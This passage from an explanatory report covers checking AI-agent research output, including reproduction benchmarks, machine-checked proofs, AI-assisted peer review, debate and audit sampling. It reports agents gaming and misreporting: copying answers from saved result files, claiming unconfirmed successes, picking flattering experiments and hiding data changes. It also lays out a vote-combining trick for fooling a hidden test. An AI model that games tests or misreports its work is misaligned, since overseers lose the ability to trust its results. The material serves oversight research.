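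The corrections were necessary because capable agents had exposed flaws in the test. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. In some of the 20, the agent could read the answer in a file of old results without running anything. An agent could do the same with the deception paper if its code came with a file of saved scores. Anyone who delegates a rerun should delete the saved results first.

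High scores on CORE-Bench also don't show that most published code works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks come from a site whose projects were already likely to be reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

An agent's confidence is little help in deciding which reruns to trust. Nadgir and colleagues ran repeated trials of five agents, which succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. The agents' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

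A successful rerun can also reproduce a result that was partly luck. Training involves random choices, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed. If the deception method did well partly because of its seed, a rerun with the same seed will show the same advantage. Using several new seeds takes more compute but tests whether the gain depends on the seed.

### Writing the code afresh

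New code written from the paper alone is a more demanding test, because it is less likely to inherit the original's bugs. PaperBench tests whether agents can write such code for 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference without using the authors' code. Graders score each attempt against a detailed list of requirements that the original authors helped write. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave its agents 24 hours and one graphics processor per paper. A full evaluation cost about $832 with GPT-5.4 as the grader, which limited how often the researchers could repeat it.

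Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, compared what agents can do with different amounts of help. They chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each one, they fixed a result to reproduce and a margin of tolerance before any agent started. Four agents then tried each paper once:

| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
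| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The agents used DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Meta models. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these figures don't show the best that AI can do. No person attempted the same papers, and some of the results may be impossible for anyone to reproduce. For a rough comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code.

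Many of the failures were careless. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of the available computing time. The agents also misjudged their own work, claiming 128 successes when an audit confirmed 73. MiniMax's agent claimed 43 successes and had 10, though DeepSeek's underclaimed, reporting 19 when it had 27. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, traced each number back to the run that produced it instead of relying on the agent's report.

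With success rates like these, a failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose that 80 of 100 papers report a result that a careful person could reproduce, and that an agent succeeds on 40 of those 80 and on one of the other 20. Of the agent's 41 successes, 40 (98%) are on reproducible papers. But 40 of its 59 failures are also on reproducible papers, so treating each failure as a refutation would be wrong 68% of the time.

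Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, propose making such attempts part of peer review. Agents would run the submitted code, write their own version from the paper, and give reviewers both sets of results. Comparing the results can help locate a problem. If the submitted code produces the 82% and the new code does not, the paper may have omitted something important. The agents would also list every decision they had to make because the paper was unclear.

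In July 2026, Hugging Face's public challenge *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) tried something similar on a large scale, inviting people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and publish the records. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that an automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers examined. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single attempt is often not enough to settle a claim.

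Some of these attempts hardly tested the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant called JIghomena tried to reproduce an alignment paper about how models become deceptive when they learn to cheat on coding tests. For the experiment, JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths problems. JIghomena recorded that the attempt verified none of the paper's claims, but a simple count of replication attempts would still include it.

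### New data and the wrong benchmark

The deception method also worked on a larger model and in simulated conversations. This rules out many quirks of the original set-up as the explanation, but all the tests could still share a mistake.

Suppose a benchmark infers a model's belief from its answer to a neutral question, then counts a lie only if the model gives a different answer under pressure. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally and Sydney when pressured, the benchmark records a lie. But if a model has been trained to answer Sydney both times and still believes the answer is Canberra, the benchmark records an honest mistake instead of a lie.

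Researchers would see the improved score again if they reran the original code, wrote new code, tested other models or used any other benchmark that defines belief in the same way. The conclusion that the method reduces deception would still be false.

A test that measures belief differently could expose the problem. For example, the checker could ask the model to plan a visit to Australia's parliament and see which city it chooses. One such test may be more informative than ten more benchmarks that all rely on neutral questions.

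### Plans fixed in advance

Rerunning an experiment can't reveal the experiments that a researcher left out. To limit selective reporting, researchers can commit to a plan before they have any results. For the deception method, they would specify the model, the test, the number of training runs and the score that would count as failure. Later changes to the plan would then be visible. For each important file, Navaie also proposes publishing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

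A plan has to cover the whole search. Chen and colleagues froze each write-up in advance, but the reported result was still the best of about 150, so the final report could be selective even if each plan was written honestly. A better plan would state how many methods the agent may try and reserve one final test for the best one.

An agent working from a fixed plan can still report a surprising finding as exploratory and plan a new experiment to test it. But committing to a benchmark in advance doesn't correct its flaws. If the benchmark misses consistent lies, everyone who follows the plan will use the same faulty measure.

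### How a hidden test wears out

Keeping test questions secret prevents an agent from training on them, but every score it receives still reveals some information about the test. With enough scores, the agent can do well on the test without learning anything useful.

Suppose a hidden test has 200 yes-or-no questions, and an agent submits 150 sets of random guesses. If it simply reports its best set, it will score about 59%, as in the earlier example of selection bias. It can do much better by combining them:

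1. A random set's score lands an average of 2.8 points away from 50%. When a set scores below 50%, the agent reverses all its answers, so that it scores above 50% instead.
2. Each set is now right on about 52.8% of the questions. For a typical question, that means about 79 of the 150 sets have the right answer.
3. The agent takes a majority vote on each question. The vote is right about 75% of the time.

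The agent scores 75% without reading any of the questions, but it would still score 50% on new ones. Chen and colleagues blocked this trick by requiring a trained model instead of a list of answers. A milder version is still possible, because an agent that keeps every change that raises its score will gradually fit its method to the test.

Nadgir and colleagues describe how human developers also adjust their prompts, time limits and error handling to the quirks of a fixed benchmark. Strictly limiting submissions and reporting only whether a method passed both slow this process, but the test eventually needs new questions. Salunkhe and colleagues designed their test so that others can rebuild it each year from new conference papers.

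### What a machine-checked proof settles

A valid proof stays valid however many times people check it. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 that concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An AI system wrote the proof, which is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read. A day later, experts certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They applied four tests from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such claims that had appeared the week before:

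1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a proof that could add its own axioms could assume the answer.

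The kernel could also have a bug that makes it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers had to fix several in August. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has never seen one do so without being told to.

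In response, Breitner supervised Claude in writing a new checker, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent and that the software running the checker works properly. The Riemann proof passed this checker, the official kernel and several others written in different programming languages, so a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

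The first test is different, because only people can say what a statement was meant to express. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. If someone had accidentally written a version that covered only zeros with real part above 1, it would have been easy to prove, since there are none, and every kernel would have accepted the proof.

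Here, experts in both Lean and number theory had examined the statement in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had also described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof appeared, so the statement could not have been adjusted to suit the result.

Descriptions of proofs often get less care than the proofs themselves. In *The Footprint Moved*, the small website Artificial Wasteland applied the same tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every proof, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files had proved.

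### Why honesty is harder to state

There is no agreed formal statement of "this model is honest". One attempt might be that, for every question and every form of pressure, the model gives the same answer as it does to the neutral version of the question. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, so this statement would be either true or false if the questions and pressures were precisely listed.

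Proving the statement for a model with two billion parameters would be extremely difficult, and even a valid proof wouldn't establish honesty. A model that always answers "Sydney" satisfies the statement, as does one that refuses to answer anything. To rule out a model that lies consistently, the proof would have to show that the model's answers match its beliefs. That requires a formula that computes the model's beliefs from its parameters, and no such formula is generally accepted.

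Mathematicians could be confident about the Riemann statement because the zeta function has an exact definition and they have been proving theorems about it for more than a century. A faulty definition would soon contradict something they already knew. People understand belief and deception mainly through examples and intuitions, which may conflict in the unusual cases that matter most. A formal proof would therefore spare them a fuzzy judgement about the evidence, but they would have to make one about the definition instead.

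Proof is more useful for narrower claims about the research itself. It could show, for instance, that a training program never opens the file of test questions, or that the scoring code implements the stated formula.

### Trying to break the result

In an adversarial replication, an independent team assumes that the claim is false and looks for conditions in which it fails, whereas an ordinary replication tries to obtain the same result. For the deception method, the team could invent new kinds of pressure, hold much longer conversations, or train the model on unrelated tasks and see whether the deception returns. A single clear failure would refute the claim that the method prevents deception. If the team finds none, the strength of the evidence for the claim depends on how thoroughly the team searched.

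Navaie argues that every major safety claim should face at least one such replication. The requirements would depend on the claim's intended use. In early exploratory work, researchers would have to label speculation clearly, record what remains uncertain and disclose conflicts of interest. Ordinary experiments would need an analysis plan, a full report of the results (including any that showed no effect) and enough material for others to repeat the work. The strictest rules would apply to claims developers use to justify releasing a system.

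Current practice falls well short of this. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers on independent verification from 0 to 2, where 1 means strong internal checks but no outside replication, and the average was about 0.6. The sample was small and hand-picked, and Navaie's team did the scoring.

Navaie suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for this work, but doesn't estimate what one replication would cost. If a replication took a researcher two weeks at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, it would cost $12,000 before computing costs. A funder that spends $10 million a year on safety research could pay for about 40 to 80 of them. The attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' study cost only about $12 each, but those agents just had to reproduce a known number, while someone trying to break a safety claim has to think of a failure that its authors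 missed.

Researchers would also spend time documenting and packaging their work, and a company that did this alone could fall behind competitors that didn't. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it. Smaller groups might struggle to comply without shared testing tools and free computing time. Some material would be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so only vetted replicators would see it.

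Nobody has yet tested whether these rules would make alignment research more reliable, and Navaie accepts that they could slow down exploratory work. The case for them is strongest where a false claim could lead to the release of a dangerous system. Even there, their value depends largely on who replicates the result. A team that uses the same benchmarks and AI models as the original researchers may miss flaws in the result because it shares their blind spots.

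## Do human reviewers check better with AI help?

A person working with an AI assistant could catch errors that either would miss alone. Two machine-learning conferences have tried this on a large scale. Many reviewers used the help, but neither conference measured whether they found more errors.

### Private advice for reviewers

ICLR ran a randomised trial of AI feedback on reviews in late 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the system, which was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and read each review alongside the paper. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

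The organisers selected 22,467 reviews at random. The system rated 2,692 of them good enough already, and its suggestions for another 829 failed automatic quality checks, so 18,946 reviews received feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 26.6% leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. But even if reviewers revised none of those, the rate for all the selected reviews would be 22%, more than double the control group's.

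Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew these examples only from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't represent everyone who received suggestions. Nearly three-quarters of them changed nothing. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the length of reviews biased the people judging them.

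The trial measured clarity and engagement, not accuracy. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer responses. Acceptance rates didn't change significantly. The system wasn't meant to suggest new criticisms, and it rarely corrected misunderstandings because to do so it had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking the authors two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The questions gave the authors something specific to answer but didn't uncover a mistake in the paper.

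### An AI review for every paper

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received a clearly labelled AI review as well as at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system could run code to test a paper's mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft review before finishing. It reviewed every paper in less than a day, for under $1 each.

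The organisers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria, and the AI reviews averaged higher than the human reviews on six. The largest gaps were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, dwell on minor issues and make unhelpful suggestions.

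Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch. Slightly more, 49.4%, agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not.

### Why a good rating doesn't mean more errors caught

To rate how well a review identifies errors, a respondent needs to know what errors the paper contains, and usually nobody does. Suppose one review makes ten technical complaints, three of them right, and another makes five, all right. A respondent who doesn't check the complaints may rate the first review higher, although it found fewer errors and made seven wrong complaints.

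The survey had other weaknesses. Respondents chose to take part, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may judge any review more harshly because their own paper is at stake, and only the human reviews came with a score that could get it rejected. The mix of raters can't fully explain the result, because reviewers and committee members also tended to prefer the AI reviews, though less strongly than authors did.

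The 13.8% figure is also hard to interpret. A reviewer may have kept her view because she had already found the important errors, or changed it because she believed a false complaint. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group of reviewers working without one. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in papers but tested only what the AI system could find by itself.

Comparing AI reviews with human ones doesn't answer the question either. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) report that AI reviews beat well-paid experts' reviews on every measure they could construct. They used human reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Even if that result holds widely, it is unclear whether a person working with an AI review does better than the AI alone. She might improve the review by removing false complaints,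 or weaken it by discarding correct ones she doesn't understand.

A direct test would plant errors in papers, give AI help to a random half of the reviewers, and count the errors and false alarms in each group's reports. An experiment at the 2026 NeurIPS conference has part of this design. It randomly assigned volunteers to review each paper with no AI help, with a language model they could use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had. Unlike the AAAI survey, the experiment can show the effect of AI help, but it also measures that effect through ratings. The published description gives no results and mentions no planted errors.

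### Automation bias and anchoring

AI help can also make people check less carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. A reviewer may accept a false complaint because it is confidently worded, or assume that a section is sound because the AI report contains no criticism of it. Anchoring is the tendency of a first opinion, whether from a machine or a person, to influence later ones. A reviewer who first reads that a paper's main weakness is its small sample will tend to focus her own reading on sample size.

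Suppose a paper has ten errors. A reviewer working alone would find three, and an AI report lists six, including two of her three, so together they could report seven. If she reads the AI report first, confirms its six errors and stops looking, the final review will miss the one that only she would have found. Finding such errors is the main reason to keep a person involved, but the help still looks like a success because the review lists twice as many errors as she would have found alone.

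The loss is greater when several reviewers start from the same AI report, because they may all stop at the same six errors.

### A journal that plans to hold back the AI report

In April 2026, the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment research, proposed as a precaution that reviewers see an AI report only after submitting an initial report of their own. A specialised service would produce the AI report for about $30, compared with the roughly $3,000 per paper that the journal thought reasonable to spend on paying reviewers.

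This protects a reviewer's first opinion only if she hasn't consulted another AI system. The journal's tentative policy lets reviewers use any AI tools, as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for what they write. A reviewer could therefore paste the paper into a chatbot before writing her initial report. An editor could at least see from the disclosure which initial reports were not fully independent.

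Keeping both reports would also let an editor measure how much the AI help changes the review. The editor could plant errors in a few papers (with the authors' consent) and count how many each reviewer found before and after reading the AI report. Some reviewers would have to reread the papers without an AI report, because people may find more errors on a second reading anyway.

*The Alignment Journal* announced its editorial board and acceptance criteria in September, and on 22 October it announced that it was open for submissions (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its homepage lists four papers under review, none of which yet has all the reviewers it needs. It describes payment for reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, but doesn't mention the delayed AI report. There is therefore no evidence yet about how well the idea works.

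The Alignment Journal may also review little of the research that AARs now produce. It looks for claims that would still matter without any particular model or benchmark, and it normally declines, without review, papers about training techniques that lack a guiding principle and rest mainly on performance. The deception method for Gemma-2-2B would probably fall into that group. But the criteria suit conceptual work, where reviewers have fewer experiments to rely on and may need more help.

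### Critique, decomposition and debate

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Bowkis and colleagues first consider simpler improvements, such as training the judges, pointing them to the important decisions in the work, and structuring discussion among experts. They expect these to fall short because human judgement has limits that better procedures can't remove. The more ambitious methods use AI systems to break a hard question into easier ones.

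One example is the claim that the agent's training method made Gemma-2-2B more honest. The model may instead have learned only to ignore whatever a user adds to a question. Both explanations predict high scores on tests where the user adds a bribe or a false statement. The details below are invented unless stated otherwise.

In **critique**, an AI system looks for flaws and a person checks them. For example, the AI might point out that the tests only add misleading text, so a model that ignored all added text would also pass. The reviewer then only has to read the test questions to see whether this is true. Critique works best for flaws that are hard to notice but easy to confirm. It doesn't help with flaws that the AI also misses, and a long list of plausible but false complaints could use up the reviewer's time.

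In **decomposition**, the reviewer or an AI system divides the claim into smaller questions:

1. Did the model's scores on the pressure tests rise? Someone can rerun the code.
2. Does the model still accept true statements from a user? Someone can test it on new questions with known answers.
3. Does it still follow harmless instructions? In the real study, the model's score for following instructions fell, which gives the sceptic some support.
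4. Given these results, is it fair to call the model more honest?

A reviewer can check the answers to the first three questions. The fourth still requires judgement, but she can make it with the relevant facts available.

In **debate**, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. The defender of the method says that the training data included true statements, which the model had to accept. The sceptic replies that the trained model rejects 30 out of 100 new true statements. The defender accepts the count but argues that 25 of the 30 were ambiguous. The dispute now depends largely on those 25 statements, which the reviewer can read in a few minutes.

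Debate relies on the assumption that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for mistakes. It could fail if both systems overlook the same flaw, which is a real danger when they have similar training. It could also fail if the argument depends on a point the reviewer can't judge.

The Alignment Journal describes a related 2025 proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu that swaps the roles by having a paper's author and reviewer argue their cases to an AI arbitrator. Allen-Zhu and Xu consider arbitration easier than reviewing because both sides have already set out the arguments. Their experiments used a single rejected ICLR paper, so the evidence is thin.

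### What happened when people had help

The best-known experiments on human accuracy used much simpler tasks than judging research. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries. Criticisms written by a language model helped the participants find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

Early results for debate were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. These participants answered about as accurately as people who saw no arguments.

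Later experiments found a benefit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two language models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from the text. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

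Some of that gain could have come from the quotations alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used a tougher comparison, with human debaters instead of models. Some judges heard two experts debate, and others heard a single expert, who could also quote the story but argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with a single expert, so hearing an opponent helped even when both groups could see quotations. A reviewer with one confident AI report and nobody to challenge it is in a similar position to the judges who heard a single expert.

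In all the debate experiments, the correct answer could be found from a text, and in the two later ones the debaters could quote the decisive passage. No passage can settle what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. These results show that the right kind of help can improve human judgement, but they give little idea of how much it would help with alignment research.

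### Are the smaller questions easy enough?

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions may be as fuzzy as the original question. One of their examples is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each smaller question correctly, but experts may disagree on questions like this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

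Bowkis and colleagues reply that the smaller questions don't have to be easy, because decomposition is still useful if people can judge each one more accurately than the original question. They regard how often this holds in alignment research as an open question.

The number of questions matters too. Suppose a reviewer judges the original claim correctly 60% of the time and each smaller question correctly 90% of the time. If the conclusion needs four right answers and her mistakes are independent, she will get all four right 66% of the time, a small improvement. If it needs ten, that falls to 35%. Combining answers is harder still when their errors are related. A debate can avoid some of this difficulty by concentrating on the one or two points that the two sides dispute.

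Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing critique, decomposition and debate on questions that specialists can answer reliably and other people can't. The specialists' answers would show whether these methods made non-specialists more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would be closer to an overseer's real task than any of the reading experiments, and the organisers would know how many errors the second team missed.

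## How should limited human checking time be spent?

Critique and debate may make each human check more accurate, but people still won't have time to check everything that AI agents write. Someone has to decide which papers people read, what they look at besides the paper, and what happens when they find a problem.

### One thousand papers and one screen

Suppose AI agents write 1,000 alignment papers, and 200 of them contain a serious flaw. A model reviewer screens them all. It flags 70% of the flawed papers, roughly the share of planted errors that the best systems found, and 10% of the sound ones:

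| | Screen flags | Screen clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

People have time to check 300 papers. It makes sense to start with the flagged ones, because 64% of them are flawed, compared with 7.7% of the cleared ones.

But people can learn what the screen missed only by checking papers it cleared. If they checked only flagged papers, they would find 140 flawed papers and 80 false alarms whether the screen had missed no flawed papers or 400.

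If people spend their other 80 checks on a random sample of the 780 cleared papers, they can expect to find about six flawed ones. That would suggest the screen missed about 59 flawed papers in total and has a detection rate of about 70%. This estimate is rough, because finding six would be unsurprising if the screen had missed anywhere from about 27 to 120, which corresponds to a detection rate between 84% and 54%.

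Sampling matters even more if the agents can revise a paper until it passes the screen. The number of flagged papers will then fall, even if the papers still have flaws the screen can't detect.

### How many papers to check

Suppose a share p of the papers is flawed, and a checker notices the flaw in a flawed paper with probability s. One random check finds a flaw with probability p × s, so n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p × s)ⁿ. To have a chance c of finding at least one flaw, the overseer needs this probability to fall to 1 − c. Solving for n gives:

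n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p × s)

If 5% of papers are flawed and the overseer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, a perfect checker has to read 59 papers. A checker who notices 70% of flaws has to read 85. The table shows how many papers a 95% chance requires in other cases:

| Share of papers flawed | Perfect check | 70% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 199 |
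| 1% | 299 | 427 | 998 |

The last column is a warning, because the *BMJ*'s reviewers did no better than that on major errors. The formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample, so a small batch needs slightly fewer checks. It also uses an average detection rate, so it can't account for kinds of error that checkers consistently miss.

### Finding a flaw and counting flaws

A sample of 59 papers can show that a batch contains flawed papers, but it gives little idea of how many. If a perfect checker reads 59 papers and finds exactly one flawed, the true share of flawed papers could plausibly be from 0.04% to 9%, or between four and about 900 papers in a batch of 10,000.

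If the checker finds no flaws in 59 papers, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the papers are flawed, or fewer than about 7% if the checker notices only 70% of flaws. To estimate a flawed share of around 5% to within two percentage points, people would have to check about 456 papers.

The right sample size depends on the decision the check will inform. One flaw may be enough to show that the agents' scoring code is broken, but anyone who wants to rely on the whole batch needs to know roughly how many flaws it contains.

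### Checking the papers that matter most

Some flaws do more harm than others. Suppose a flaw in a typical paper does one unit of harm, and a flaw in a paper that a developer cites as a reason to release a model does 20. Checking a typical flagged paper then prevents an average of 0.64 units of harm. Checking a release paper that the screen has cleared prevents an average of 0.077 × 20, or about 1.5 units, so people should check the release paper first.

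Suppose 40 of the 780 cleared papers in the example bear directly on a release. People read all 40 and spend their other 40 checks on a random sample of the remaining 740. They find eight flawed papers among the release-related papers and three in the sample.

To estimate how many flaws the screen missed, the overseer should count the eight found in the important papers as they are, since all of those papers were checked, and scale up only the three found in the other 40. This gives 8 + (3/40 × 740), or about 64. Scaling up all 11 as if the 80 papers were one random sample would give 107, which is too high because important papers made up half of the checks but only 5% of the cleared papers.

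Deciding which papers matter is a fuzzy judgement, and people should make it instead of leaving it to the agents that wrote the papers. The list also needs regular updating, because a paper that introduces a benchmark may seem minor until 50 later papers rely on it. The random sample gives some chance of checking important papers that nobody put on the list.

### Testing the checkers

So far, we have assumed that the people in this example notice every flaw. To measure how many they notice, an overseer can mix papers with planted errors into the pile without telling them which ones. If they catch 14 out of 20, their estimated detection rate is about 70%, but with so few papers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Measuring the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 planted papers, so it may be easiest to add a few each month and keep a running total.

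Reviewers can then use the result to correct other estimates. If the estimate of 64 missed papers had come from checkers who notice 70% of flaws, the true number would be closer to 91.

The test should look as much like ordinary work as possible. Zubeldia and colleagues spread their planted errors across several copies of each paper because a paper full of mistakes would be unrealistic. The test also needs unaltered papers to measure false alarms. Someone must keep a list of the altered papers and withdraw them afterwards so that nobody relies on them.

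Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so it also helps to base them on real flaws. When a replication exposes a mistake that checkers missed, the overseer can plant the same kind of mistake in later papers.

### What two reviewers both missed

Two people who read the same papers separately can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50 different errors.

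The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or half. If she finds half of all errors, her 30 must be half of the total, so there are about 60 errors and both reviewers missed about ten. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors and share c of them:

total errors ≈ a × b / c

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that it usually comes close when there are many errors and the proofreaders work independently. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the idea to an 1896 estimate of how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and finds that the usual formulas often underestimate the total.

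The estimate falls further when reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. Suppose there are really 80 errors. Two independent reviewers who find 40 and 30 of them would share about 15, and the formula would correctly give 80. If both tend to notice the obvious errors, they might share 20 instead, and the estimate falls to 60. The extra overlap makes it look as though they have found a larger share of the errors than they have.

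Errors that neither reviewer can see distort the estimate even more. If a paper contains another 40 of them, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 don't change, so the estimate is still 60 when the true total is 100. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to have this problem, so an overseer should treat their estimate as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on code and the other on statistics, few errors will appear on both lists, even if together they have found most of them. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they add to each reviewer's total but rarely to the overlap. The reviewers should therefore do the same job, and someone should confirm each error before counting it. The reviewers also need to record which errors they found, not just how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers methods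 for inspectors who kept only separate totals, but notes that counting the defects they found in common should make the estimate more precise.

### The paper alone or the whole record

An agent's finished paper leaves out most of what the agent did. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that write complete papers, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data, choosing flattering measures, and reporting whichever experiment did best on the test data.

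To test for the last of these, they showed each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or invented their own, without mentioning it in the paper.

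Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find these pitfalls in research projects, half of which contained the pitfall in question. The last two columns apply its average rates to the 1,000 papers in the running example:

| What the auditor saw | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flawed papers found (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 94 | 354 |
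| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 157 | 240 |

Given only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its detection rate from 32% to 67% for selective reporting and from 47% to 83% for leaked data. The study supplied logs and code together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and it raised far too many false alarms even with the logs and code.

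In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an automated research system, but had to leave out 92, mostly because the data or trained models were missing. In 28 of the other 96, the code didn't support the paper's claims. Some used a different method from the one described, and others leaked test data. Rerunning the code alone would have missed some of these problems, because it reproduced the reported results in 33 projects, including eight where the code didn't support the paper's claims.

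Shen and colleagues' auditing tool found 23 of the 28 mismatched projects and raised 16 false alarms. They also adapted Luo and colleagues' auditor, which found all 28 but flagged 94 of the 96 projects, so it would save an overseer almost no time.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested a research system that saves an organised record of every step. They took 50 claims from its report, altered 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of false claims it flagged with the share of flagged claims that were false, and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with the report alone. Each altered claim contradicted the record by design, so the test doesn't show that an auditor would notice a mistake in the research itself.

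How a system organises its record also matters. In one test on another agent's logs, the altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

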